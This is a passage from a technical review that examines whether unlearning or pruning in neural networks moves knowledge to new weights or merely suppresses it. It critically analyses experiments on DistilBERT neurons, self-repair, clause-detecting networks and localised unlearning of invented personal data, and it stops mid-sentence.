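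To distinguish recovery from repair, experimenters need to measure performance on questions outside the forget set, including harmless ones from the same field, before and after retraining. If accuracy on forgotten biology rises from 25% to 55% while accuracy on harmless biology stays at 60%, repair is an unlikely explanation. If accuracy on harmless biology also rises from 25% to 55%, the result provides little evidence about hidden facts. Experimenters also need to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. This is easy with invented birthdays, but for a fact from pretraining it usually means training another model from scratch.

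## Pruned concept neurons that return after retraining

The language-model result that most resembles relocation comes from *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024). The researchers took small models that could recognise names, set to zero the neurons that responded most to place names, and retrained them. The models soon recognised place names almost as well as before, and the researchers concluded that the concept had moved to earlier layers.

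They used DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2, apparently the smallest version, since their results list only 12 layers. They first fine-tuned each model to label names in news text as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous.

To find the neurons (single numbers in a layer's output vector) that respond to place names, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over the tokens in each category and added up the differences:

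$$r(z) = \sum_{z' \neq z} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

where $q(z)$ is the neuron's average activity on category $z$. If the only categories are place names and everything else, a neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on the rest scores 0.7. A neuron that goes quiet at place names can score just as highly, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference.

A neuron's *saliency* is its position in the resulting ranking, counted in groups of 100. It is 1 for the top 100 neurons and falls towards 0 at the bottom. The researchers set the weights of the neurons in the top half of the ranking to zero and retrained the model for eight epochs, or passes through the training data.

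*Similarity* compares a neuron after retraining with the same neuron before pruning. The researchers took the five tokens that best characterised the neuron's activity at each point, converted them into word vectors, averaged each set and measured the angle between the two averages. A score of 1 means that the averages point in the same direction, and the researchers treated any score above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

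The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Names tested | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | All | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | Places | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
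| DistilBERT, person-name neurons | People | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | All | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | All | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After retraining, a larger share of DistilBERT's salient neurons were in its middle layers and a smaller share were in its last layer. Neurons with high saliency tended to have high similarity, so Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already held a related concept were "primed" to acquire the pruned one. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded most to "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus".

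### A ranking that shifts without any learning

Because saliency is a rank, a neuron's saliency can rise even if the neuron hasn't changed. Suppose a model has 5,000 neurons and one of them ranks 3,000th for place names, which gives it a saliency of about 0.4. If zeroing the top 2,500 neurons moves them to the bottom of the ranking, this neuron becomes the 500th, with a saliency of about 0.9.

This affects the comparison between layers too. Pruning removed far more neurons from DistilBERT's last layer than from its middle layers, so fewer were left there to move up. The middle column below shows what would happen if the surviving neurons moved up the ranking and learned nothing. It follows from the "before" column, because all of DistilBERT's layers have the same width. (The paper describes its figures as percentages of the neurons in each layer, but each column adds up to 100, so they seem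 to be shares of all the salient neurons.)

| Layer | Share of salient neurons before pruning | Expected share if survivors only moved up | Share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

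After retraining, layers 4 to 6 had more of the salient neurons than this calculation predicts, and the earlier layers had fewer. If retraining moved the concept at all, it seems to have moved it towards the later layers. The paper's diagram of DistilBERT fits this, since it shows the most salient neurons still in the later layers after retraining.

The evidence for priming has a related problem: a neuron that learned nothing would look exactly like a primed one. It would still respond to the same tokens, so its similarity would be close to 1, and pruning would have raised its saliency. The results for person names also fit the priming explanation poorly. Layers 5 and 6 had the highest average saliency after retraining, but their average similarity was only 0.11 and 0.04. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between the two measures.

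Even a real rise in saliency would be only a correlation, because a neuron may respond to place names without the model using it to label them. Zeroing the original neurons showed that DistilBERT needed at least some of them, but the researchers did not zero the neurons that became salient later.

Pruning also removed more than one concept. Zeroing half of DistilBERT's neurons destroyed its ability to recognise names of every kind, much as a very large brain lesion might impair fear in general. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons lowered the F1 score by 0.224, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it by only 0.049. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts. But if the ranking had picked out the neurons that mattered most for the task, removing them should have lowered the score more. DistilGPT2 also finished with a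 higher score than it started with, so some of its apparent recovery must come from the additional training.

The two DistilGPT2 experiments give different figures for the model before pruning. In the concept-pruning experiment, the last layer's share of salient neurons falls from 26% before pruning to 8% after retraining. In the random-pruning experiment, it rises from 7% to 28%. Both experiments should start from much the same model, so the paper may have swapped the columns in one table. The concept-pruning table is more likely to be the reversed one, because the last layer's share in GPT-2 rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. If it is reversed, the place-name neurons in DistilGPT2 became more concentrated in the last layer after retraining.

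### Teaching the concept again

The retraining data contained the same thousands of labelled place names the model had first learned from, so the model could relearn the concept from the labels without carrying it over from the pruned neurons. Recovery within two epochs was not much faster than the original fine-tuning, which took three.

To test whether any of the skill survived pruning, the researchers could have given the same pruning and training to a model that had never learned to label place names. If the original model did no better than this control after retraining, its recovery would not show that it had kept the skill. Testing on held-out names works for unrelated facts such as random birthdays, but it would not be enough here, because a model that learns to label Oslo and Lima as places will probably label Ghent as one too.

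To show that the concept had moved, the researchers would also have to zero the newly salient neurons in both the retrained model and a copy of the original. If this damaged the retrained model much more, the skill would have come to depend on neurons it had not needed before. Even then, the model might have learned the skill from scratch in those neurons, using the labels.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with models that were never taught the forgotten material. The researchers trained speech recognition models on German, then switched them abruptly to French. Within 4,000 training steps, the models' accuracy on German had fallen to about their accuracy on scrambled audio. When retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models trained on English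 before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German specifically.

The models had therefore kept something, but it reduced the retraining they needed by only about a seventh. Without the comparison, someone could easily have mistaken the whole recovery for a return of the old knowledge. The researchers also swapped groups of layers with the French-only models, and the advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest ones. Those layers had processed German sounds from the start and apparently never lost all trace of them, so this doesn't look like relocation.

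*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) studies a method that directs what a language model learns from chosen data into weights that developers can later remove. After removal, the model needed as many steps to relearn the material as a model trained on strictly filtered data needed to learn it, so by this measure little or nothing useful was left.

In a simulation, researchers can control whether lost information is supplied again from outside. *What should we forget?* (2025) describes a simulation in which deleting a third of the entries in a memory store cut accuracy on those entries from 0.947 to chance. Accuracy returned to 0.939 when later experience contained the same information. Without that experience, none of the information came back, even though an undamaged store still held it. The researchers built the simulation so that deleted entries were completely gone, which nobody can assume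 of a pruned language model.

New weights can also acquire a concept without it moving there from the old ones. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested this kind of learning in image generators that had lost the ability to paint in the style of Van Gogh. The researchers froze all the existing weights, added a small set of new ones and trained only those on 2,000 pictures in that style. Within 100 steps, most of the generators could produce it again. The change was in the new weights, but it came from the pictures, perhaps with help from features that the frozen weights still contained.

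Retraining can restore an ability to its original place in a model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports on a model that had lost its mechanism for completing a range of years with a later year. After three epochs of retraining, the same attention head and MLP block performed the task again. Something similar could have happened in DistilBERT, since Lo and colleagues don't say that they kept the pruned weights at zero during retraining.

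Sometimes an ability doesn't return at all. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), researchers removed the 10% of neurons with the largest weights from two image classifiers, and accuracy was still at chance after 20 epochs of retraining. The classifiers recovered when the researchers removed any other 10% instead.

### Rats and mice that learn after damage

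DistilBERT's recovery resembles that of Zelikowsky and colleagues' rats, which lost their fear of a chamber after dorsal hippocampus lesions and then learned it again from new shocks. In both cases, the experimenters taught the lost material again. Giustino and Maren note that rats lesioned *before* any training can often learn the fear too. These rats correspond to the never-taught model because they have no earlier memory of the chamber that could have moved.

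Such learning can depend on different tissue. *Network supporting contextual fear learning after dorsal hippocampal damage has increased dependence* reports a greater reliance on the retrosplenial cortex. But recovered learning doesn't always depend on a new location. *Properties of Contextual Memory Formed in the Absence of αCaMKII Autophosphorylation* studied mutant mice that lack one form of synaptic strengthening in CA1 but could still learn to fear a chamber after five pairings of a tone and a shock. The researchers suspected that another brain region had taken over. To check, they destroyed the dorsal hippocampus a day after training. The mutants' fear of the chamber fell as much as that of normal mice, so the mutants were still using the hippocampus. Lo and colleagues needed a lesion like this to test their claim about the middle layers.

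### Larger models and shifting maps

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats the whole experiment (pruning, retraining and searching for the new location) on a larger language model. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*. They searched three models, each with three to eight billion weights, for the weights that matter most for writing code. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on code, and left out weights that scored just as highly on ordinary text.

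Zeroing this region, at most 0.5% of the weights, cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of programming problems from 62.8% to zero. Zeroing the same number of other weights of similar size left the score at 59.8%. A ranking of important units should produce this difference, which DistilGPT2 did not show. But the region wasn't exclusive to code, because the model's score on mathematics problems also fell sharply.

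The researchers then compressed the models, or compared a fully fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned by a less resource-intensive method, and mapped the region again. The new map typically contained only about 60% of the old region. Repeating the procedure on an unchanged model recovered more than 92%, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. Yet zeroing the old region still abolished or nearly abolished coding in almost every case. In 20 of 21 comparisons, the weights that appeared on both maps mattered more than those that appeared on only one.

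So a map of important units can change a great deal while the ability still depends on the old site. Kum and colleagues did not remove the region and retrain, so their experiment can't show where a lost ability would return. But their result is a good reason not to treat a changed saliency map, like the one from DistilBERT, as evidence that the ability has moved.

### Compensation within a single pass

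A network can also compensate for damage without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with seven billion parameters the beginnings of factual sentences, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output for a different sentence. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's logit. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads, though the model compensates through a larger contribution from an existing layer.

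This *self-repair* is usually measured as the difference between the expected effect of disabling a component and the actual effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If disabling the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

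All of this happens in one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. The weights don't change during the pass, so no stored fact can have moved, and whatever makes up for the damage must come from weights that were already there. The disabled layer may never have stored the fact, and may have been only one of several routes from Lindqvist's name to "Ghent".

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to a rescaling step, in which the model brings its final hidden state to a standard size before computing its logits. Removing a component tends to shrink the hidden state, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but its strength varied greatly from token to token, and they doubted that it had any single explanation.

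In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose an explanation for why one layer can seem to compensate when another is disabled. Suppose a model is asked for Lindqvist's birthplace. Layer 12 adds 3 to the logit of "Ghent", and layer 20 always subtracts a third of whatever layer 12 adds, so the total is 2. If someone disables layer 12, layer 20 has nothing left to subtract, and the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. Layer 20 seems to have made up the missing 1, but it has only stopped subtracting and never contained Lindqvist's birthplace.

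To test this, the researchers had four models of seven to nine billion weights judge statements true or false, and weakened the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. If a later unit behaves like layer 20 in the example, its contribution $E$ should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (intact) to 0 (gone), and "own" is what the unit contributes without the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the unit opposes the signal. Of the 81 later units the researchers examined, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The lines also predicted the units' behaviour fairly well at signal strengths not used to fit them. However, the researchers had selected units that favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

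Layers seem to oppose each other in many undamaged models too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer partly reverses what the previous one added in five of the seven model families they studied, though not in GPT-2.

Some models also have genuine backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for attention heads that matter little in the intact model but a great deal once the main ones are disabled, and reports that the method also works on eight models besides GPT-2. It shows that measuring one component at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. This complicates any search for copies that existed before fine-tuning. Disabling layer 20 before fine-tuning might change nothing, even if layer 20 had its own copy of "Ghent". An experimenter would have to disable layer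 12 first to expose the copy.

Self-repair may matter less in large models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the text, and compared models when the heads' lost contribution was 0.5 logits. A model with 410 million weights made up for the entire loss, while one with 12 billion still lost about 0.38 logits. The smaller model normally suppresses the retrieved name much more strongly, so it has more suppression to release when the heads are disabled. The task uses names in the prompt, so compensation for a missing stored fact might scale differently.

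The closest animal experiment silenced CA1 with light. The mice needed time before they could recall a month-old fear memory, whereas a language model compensates within the same forward pass.

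## Networks whose storage site is known in advance

Lo and colleagues used a ranking to find DistilBERT's place-name neurons, and Kum and colleagues used a different ranking to find coding weights. Neither group could check its results against the true storage site, because nobody knows where an ordinarily trained model stores anything. Researchers often compare one localisation method with another instead. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues object in *LACUNA* (2026) that this is circular, since two methods that both point to layer 12 may both be wrong. They also cite earlier work in which such methods picked out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts. Those neurons may help with memorised text in general rather than store any particular text.

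Repeating a localisation method doesn't show whether it finds the right storage site. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tests the stability of its own method with four independent runs for each model and subject. Stable results make noise a less likely explanation, but all four runs could identify the same wrong site.

There are two ways around this. Researchers can study a network so small that they can read its weights, or they can decide where a larger network will store something before it learns it. (Kitamura and colleagues did something similar when they labelled cells on the day of the shocks, but they recorded which cells took part and did not choose them.)

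### A network that stores clauses

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues took the first approach in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. Their networks take a list of variables, each true (1) or false (0), and work out whether the list satisfies a logical formula. One of the formulas, with its variables renumbered in order, is

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee (x_9 \wedge x_{10} \wedge x_{11} \wedge x_{12}) \vee (x_{13} \wedge x_{14} \wedge x_{15} \wedge x_{16})$$

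where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. A clause plays the part of a fact, which the network could lose while keeping the others.

The simplest way for a neuron to detect the first clause would be to give each of its variables a weight of 1 and subtract 3:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3)$$

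ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron outputs 1 if all four variables are true and 0 if only three are. The second layer combines the neurons' outputs into a final answer.

Training produces a messier version of this. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a small network on eight clauses of two variables each. The network used six neurons to detect one of the clauses, and one of those six also responded to three other clauses. Identifying a clause therefore takes a set of neurons rather than a single one. Other neurons prevent false alarms by lowering the output when variables from different clauses are true together.

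Adler and colleagues could also work out the formula from the weights alone. They matched each variable with the one whose first-layer weights had the most similar pattern of absolute values. In networks trained on enough data, this almost always paired every variable correctly. Nobody can yet use the weights alone to work out what a language model with eight billion of them stores about "Ghent".

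### Erasing a clause

Kodama and colleagues erased clauses with three methods: gradient ascent, *task vectors* and distillation. For task vectors, they trained a copy of the network further on the target clause, recorded how its weights changed, and applied the opposite change to the original. For distillation, they trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on data that left out the target clause. They chose settings at which the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others.

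They then compared each neuron's weights on the target clause's variables before and after erasure, using cosine distance, which is 0 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They also retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs and recorded when detection of the target clause reached 80%. The table gives the results, with median recovery times, for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

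| Erasure method | Distance, neurons that detect clauses | Distance, neurons that prevent false alarms | Epochs to recover, target clause only | Epochs to recover, all clauses | Epochs to recover, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs never recovered |
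| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | Never | Never |

Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the weights, so it can be 0 even when they have changed. Suppose the four weights in the example neuron all shrink from 1 to 0.7. The distance is still 0, but the weights now add up to only 2.8, so the neuron never responds. The network can no longer use it to detect the clause, although the weights still mark out the clause's four variables. That would be suppression, and gradient ascent seems to do something like it.

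The recovery times also suggest suppression. Retraining on the other clauses, with no examples of the target clause, restored the target clause in nearly half of the gradient ascent runs and most of the task vector runs. When the clauses shared variables, it was restored in 83% of the gradient ascent runs and 100% of the task vector runs.

The recovery times count correct detections but not false alarms, so a network that had become more likely to answer "yes" to everything would also seem to recover. This explanation is less likely because the same retraining almost never worked on the distilled networks.

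Distillation's distance of about 1 is weak evidence of removal by itself. The new network started from random weights, so its fifth neuron doesn't correspond to the old network's fifth neuron, and even clauses it kept would probably show a large distance. The recovery times are better evidence, but even retraining on all the clauses, including the target, didn't bring the target back. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the way the new network encodes the other clauses makes it hard to add another. So the failure to recover the target may partly reflect difficulty learning it, not just its absence.

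Gradient ascent does not appear to have relocated the clause. If it had moved the clause to other neurons, those neurons' weights on the clause's variables would have changed direction, and the average distance would probably be well above 0.002.

### Returning along the path of erasure

Why would training on other clauses restore the missing one? The retraining might have changed the weights more or less at random until the clause happened to work again, or it might have reversed the erasure. To find out, Kodama and colleagues compared two sets of changes for each neuron and clause. Let $d_0$ be the changes that would exactly undo the erasure, and $d_f$ the changes that retraining made. The *parallel fraction* is the share of $d_f$'s length that lies along $d_0$:

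$$\text{Parallel fraction} = \frac{|d_f \cdot d_0|}{\|d_f\|\,\|d_0\|}$$

If erasure lowered four weights by 0.1 each, and retraining raised three of them by 0.1 and the fourth by 0.08, the fraction would be about 0.996. If retraining raised one weight by 0.1, lowered another by 0.1 and left the rest unchanged, the fraction would be 0.

For the target clauses, the fraction averaged between 0.97 and 1.00 after task vector erasure, and between 0.85 and 1.00 after gradient ascent. A random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for one of eight, the largest size in the experiments. The researchers conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding.

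But the control clauses, which nobody had tried to erase, gave similar results, from 0.91 to 1.00 after task vector erasure and from 0.71 to 0.99 after gradient ascent. So retraining seems to reverse the side effects of erasure throughout the network, and the target clause may come back as part of that reversal.

The figure of 0.42 may also be the wrong comparison, since it assumes that every direction is equally likely. In basic gradient training, a first-layer weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. When an example satisfies a four-variable clause, all four inputs are 1, so all four weights change by the same amount. Erasure would then lower them equally and retraining on the same clause would raise them equally, giving a fraction of 1 even in a network that had never learned the clause. The outcome of retraining on other clauses is less certain, but the four variables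 probably appear about equally often in the background there too. Applying the same erasure and retraining to a network that was never taught the clause would show how much of the effect comes from this symmetry.

### Personal data in chosen weights

Boglioni and colleagues took the second approach, with language models of one and seven billion weights. They divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and birth cities, into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. Then they continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people.

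For text about someone in group $g$, training changed each weight $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, m_i^{(g)}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{Loss}}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, as before, and the *mask* $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 if the weight belongs to group $g$ and 0 if it doesn't. If Lindqvist were in group 2, the sentence "Lindqvist was born in Ghent" could change only group 2's weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights. Since the researchers picked the weights one by one, each group's share lies scattered through the network, so no single layer corresponds to the "layer 12" of the earlier examples. They also tried giving each group 1% or 2% of the weights, but neither model then memorised enough to be useful.

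Training on ordinary text might still spread some of the information to other weights. But *Beyond Data Filtering* used a related masking method and found that even unlabelled text about the target topic mostly changed the designated weights.

The researchers then had the models unlearn three of the groups and keep the other three. To measure how closely the edits matched the storage site, they scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it and calculated the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Suppose two weights inside the site score 0.9 and 0.4, and two outside score 0.5 and 0.1. The inside weight scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Edits unrelated to the site give 0.5, and perfectly targeted edits give 1. The researchers tried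 several scores, including one for whether unlearning reversed the original change, and reported the highest AUC.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits the MLP blocks of a few chosen layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts to change, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can change the whole model. They also built *OracleGrad*, which is gradient difference restricted to the weights of the forget groups. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

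| Method | AUC | Share of tokens still correct, forget set | Share of tokens still correct, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63% | 59% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 37% | 98% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 18% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 2% | 100% |

For the other kinds of data and the larger model, SimNPO's AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516, and OracleGrad's was between 0.910 and 0.914. OracleGrad's AUC is high by design, and is presumably below 1 because some of the permitted weights hardly changed.

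The AUC measures how selective a method's edits are, not how much information they destroy, so a low AUC doesn't show that the method missed the storage site. If SimNPO changed every weight by a similar amount, including all those that stored the email addresses, its AUC would be about 0.5, but it might still have erased the addresses.

### Leaks after unlearning

Boglioni and colleagues looked for hidden data using a test similar to Deeb and Roger's held-out retraining test. They fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised. Then they made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten data and counted how many of 100 forgotten people had their details leaked at least once.

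AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many email addresses recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and OracleGrad left the fewest. The researchers conclude that precise edits are more likely to erase information instead of merely hiding it.

There are exceptions, though. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, despite its AUC of about 0.51. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. In that model, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the email addresses of largely the same people. Those addresses might just be harder to forget, although there were few leaks. The attack retrained only the last two layers, using the procedure that had first taught the models to answer questions, so a stronger attack might recover more data.

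Precision more clearly helped preserve the model's other abilities. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Deeb and Roger also used, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5 points.

The AUC compares where unlearning edited the model with where the data originally went, so it can't show where the data is afterwards. If SimNPO had written some of the email addresses into weights outside the original groups, its AUC could be the same. OracleGrad can't have done this, because it changed only the forget groups' weights. Anything that leaked after OracleGrad must have survived in those weights, been somewhere else already, or been easy to guess, as email addresses sometimes are. Whether SimNPO moved any addresses is an open question that a lesion test on the same models could answer.

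### Unlearning at the wrong site

If precise edits improve unlearning, editing where the knowledge is stored should work better than editing elsewhere. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and TOFU's invented authors. They first fine-tuned all of each model's weights on the authors it was to keep. Then they taught it the other authors by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors in its MLP blocks. Finally, they had the model unlearn those authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

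The table shows how well each method balanced forgetting against retention. The score is the area under a curve that plots one against the other as unlearning gets stronger, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Llama, different vectors | Llama, true site | OLMo, different vectors | OLMo, true site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
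| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3), and editing the true site gave the lower score in four of the eight comparisons. A second measure of the same balance also showed no reliable advantage. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues compared three existing localisation methods with choosing vectors at random, which did slightly better than all three in both models.

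They also tried matching each MLP block's output to that of the model before it learned the forgotten authors. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones. This is possible because an MLP block's output is a sum of contributions from its vectors. If the true site adds $0.9v$ to the output, where $v$ favours "Ghent", training can adjust another active vector so that it adds $-0.9v$, which cancels the first contribution.

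In that case, though, the original vector still favours "Ghent" as strongly as before. When the researchers changed only the wrong vectors, the right ones kept exactly the values they had learned from the forgotten authors. This didn't remove the knowledge, although it scored about as well as editing the true site. The experiment shows that changing the true site isn't necessary to stop a model from giving an answer. It doesn't show whether changing the site makes the answer harder to recover, because the researchers didn't test retraining.

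Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had found something similar for facts learned in pretraining. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to estimate which layers of the six-billion-weight model GPT-J held each of 652 facts. They then edited the facts at various layers with ROME, which changes one MLP matrix. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

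Hase and colleagues found broadly the same when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, and propose that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is an argument that relocation is possible, since a network could apparently express a fact from many places, but it isn't evidence that fine-tuning against a fact makes it move. The true storage site was also unknown in this study, so the tracing method could have been wrong about where the facts were.

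### Looking a fact up and giving the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the choice of localisation method matters because recalling a fact takes more than one step. When a model processes an athlete's name, some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the hidden state. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing identifies components that strongly affect the output, so it may mainly find the ones that extract the sport. Changing those could block the answer while leaving the lookup intact.

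The researchers found the lookup layers by training probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states and noting where accuracy rose fastest. They then trained three models, with seven to nine billion weights each, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only selected parts of each model. Afterwards they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the true answers when the researchers had chosen the parts by causal tracing, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers.

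With only three sports, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so a figure of 20% may mean that the model still tended to give the wrong sports it had learned, not that it had lost the right ones. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still recover the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of it and carried over better to multiple-choice questions.

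In their other experiments, retraining could not show a difference between the sites. When they changed the answer for every athlete in one sport, retraining on half of those athletes revealed the answer for the rest. With a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered nothing whichever parts they had edited.

### Why the results differ

| Study | How the researchers identified the site | Did they compare it with a random site of equal size? | Test for hidden facts | Did editing the site help? |
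|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boglioni and colleagues | Chose it before training | No | Retraining on other people's data | Yes for email addresses, but no more than SimNPO for number leaks |
| Lee and colleagues | Chose it before training | Yes | None | No |
| Hase and colleagues | Estimated it by causal tracing | No, they compared layers | None | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Estimated it with probes and patching | Yes | Retraining and probes | Yes for athletes' sports |

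The two studies that found no benefit measured only the model's answers, while the two that found a benefit also looked for hidden facts, so the results may conflict less than they seem to. Changes in many places can stop a model from giving an answer, but the answer may be harder to recover if the changes reach the place that supplies it. This explanation seems the most likely, but no study in the table combines a site chosen in advance, a random site for comparison and a retraining test.

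That gap matters most for LACUNA. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its objective and the weights it may change. Limiting gradient difference to an equally large random set of weights might have protected the model's other abilities just as well. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same objective at both sites. They also trained only on the forget set, whereas OracleGrad had a retain set to limit the damage.

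The experiments also stored the retained facts differently. In LACUNA, the people to keep and the people to forget had separate weights, so OracleGrad could change one group's weights without changing the other's. Lee and colleagues first trained the whole network on the authors to keep, then trained some of the same vectors on the authors to forget. Editing those vectors could therefore damage retained facts about as much as editing anywhere else.

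Research on *entanglement*, the extent to which two kinds of knowledge share structure in a network, supports this explanation. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-weight models on Wikipedia. They varied how much of the training directed biology into a small set of weights. More of this training also made the hidden states for biology more distinct from those for other topics. They then applied three methods for unlearning biology, without using information about where it was stored.

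At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other topics as the least separated one under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold and within the margin of error. So the way a model stores its knowledge can affect how much unlearning harms its other knowledge, even when the method isn't given the storage site. But the training changed both where biology knowledge was stored and how much it overlapped with everything else, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed other properties too.

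Even a correctly identified storage site could go out of date during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly mapped which connections mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on it. The importance of connections involving attention changed much more than that of connections involving MLP blocks. They suggest that restricting updates to a site found beforehand seems to work for facts because the MLP blocks that hold them are relatively stable.

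Chen and colleagues describe the changes as migration, but they measured how much each connection affected the output, which can change without any information moving. Kum and colleagues' coding weights still mattered after much of the map around them had changed. The stability of the MLP blocks is, if anything, slight evidence against relocation, because those blocks are thought to store most facts. But the models were learning tasks, and training a model to lose a fact might affect those blocks differently.

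## How to test whether knowledge has moved

To show that unlearning has moved a fact, an experimenter needs to know where the fact was beforehand, show that it survived, and then find it in a place that did not hold it before. Deeb and Roger showed that many facts survive but not where, while Boglioni and colleagues knew where their facts had started but did not look for them elsewhere afterwards. A test of relocation could combine the two methods:

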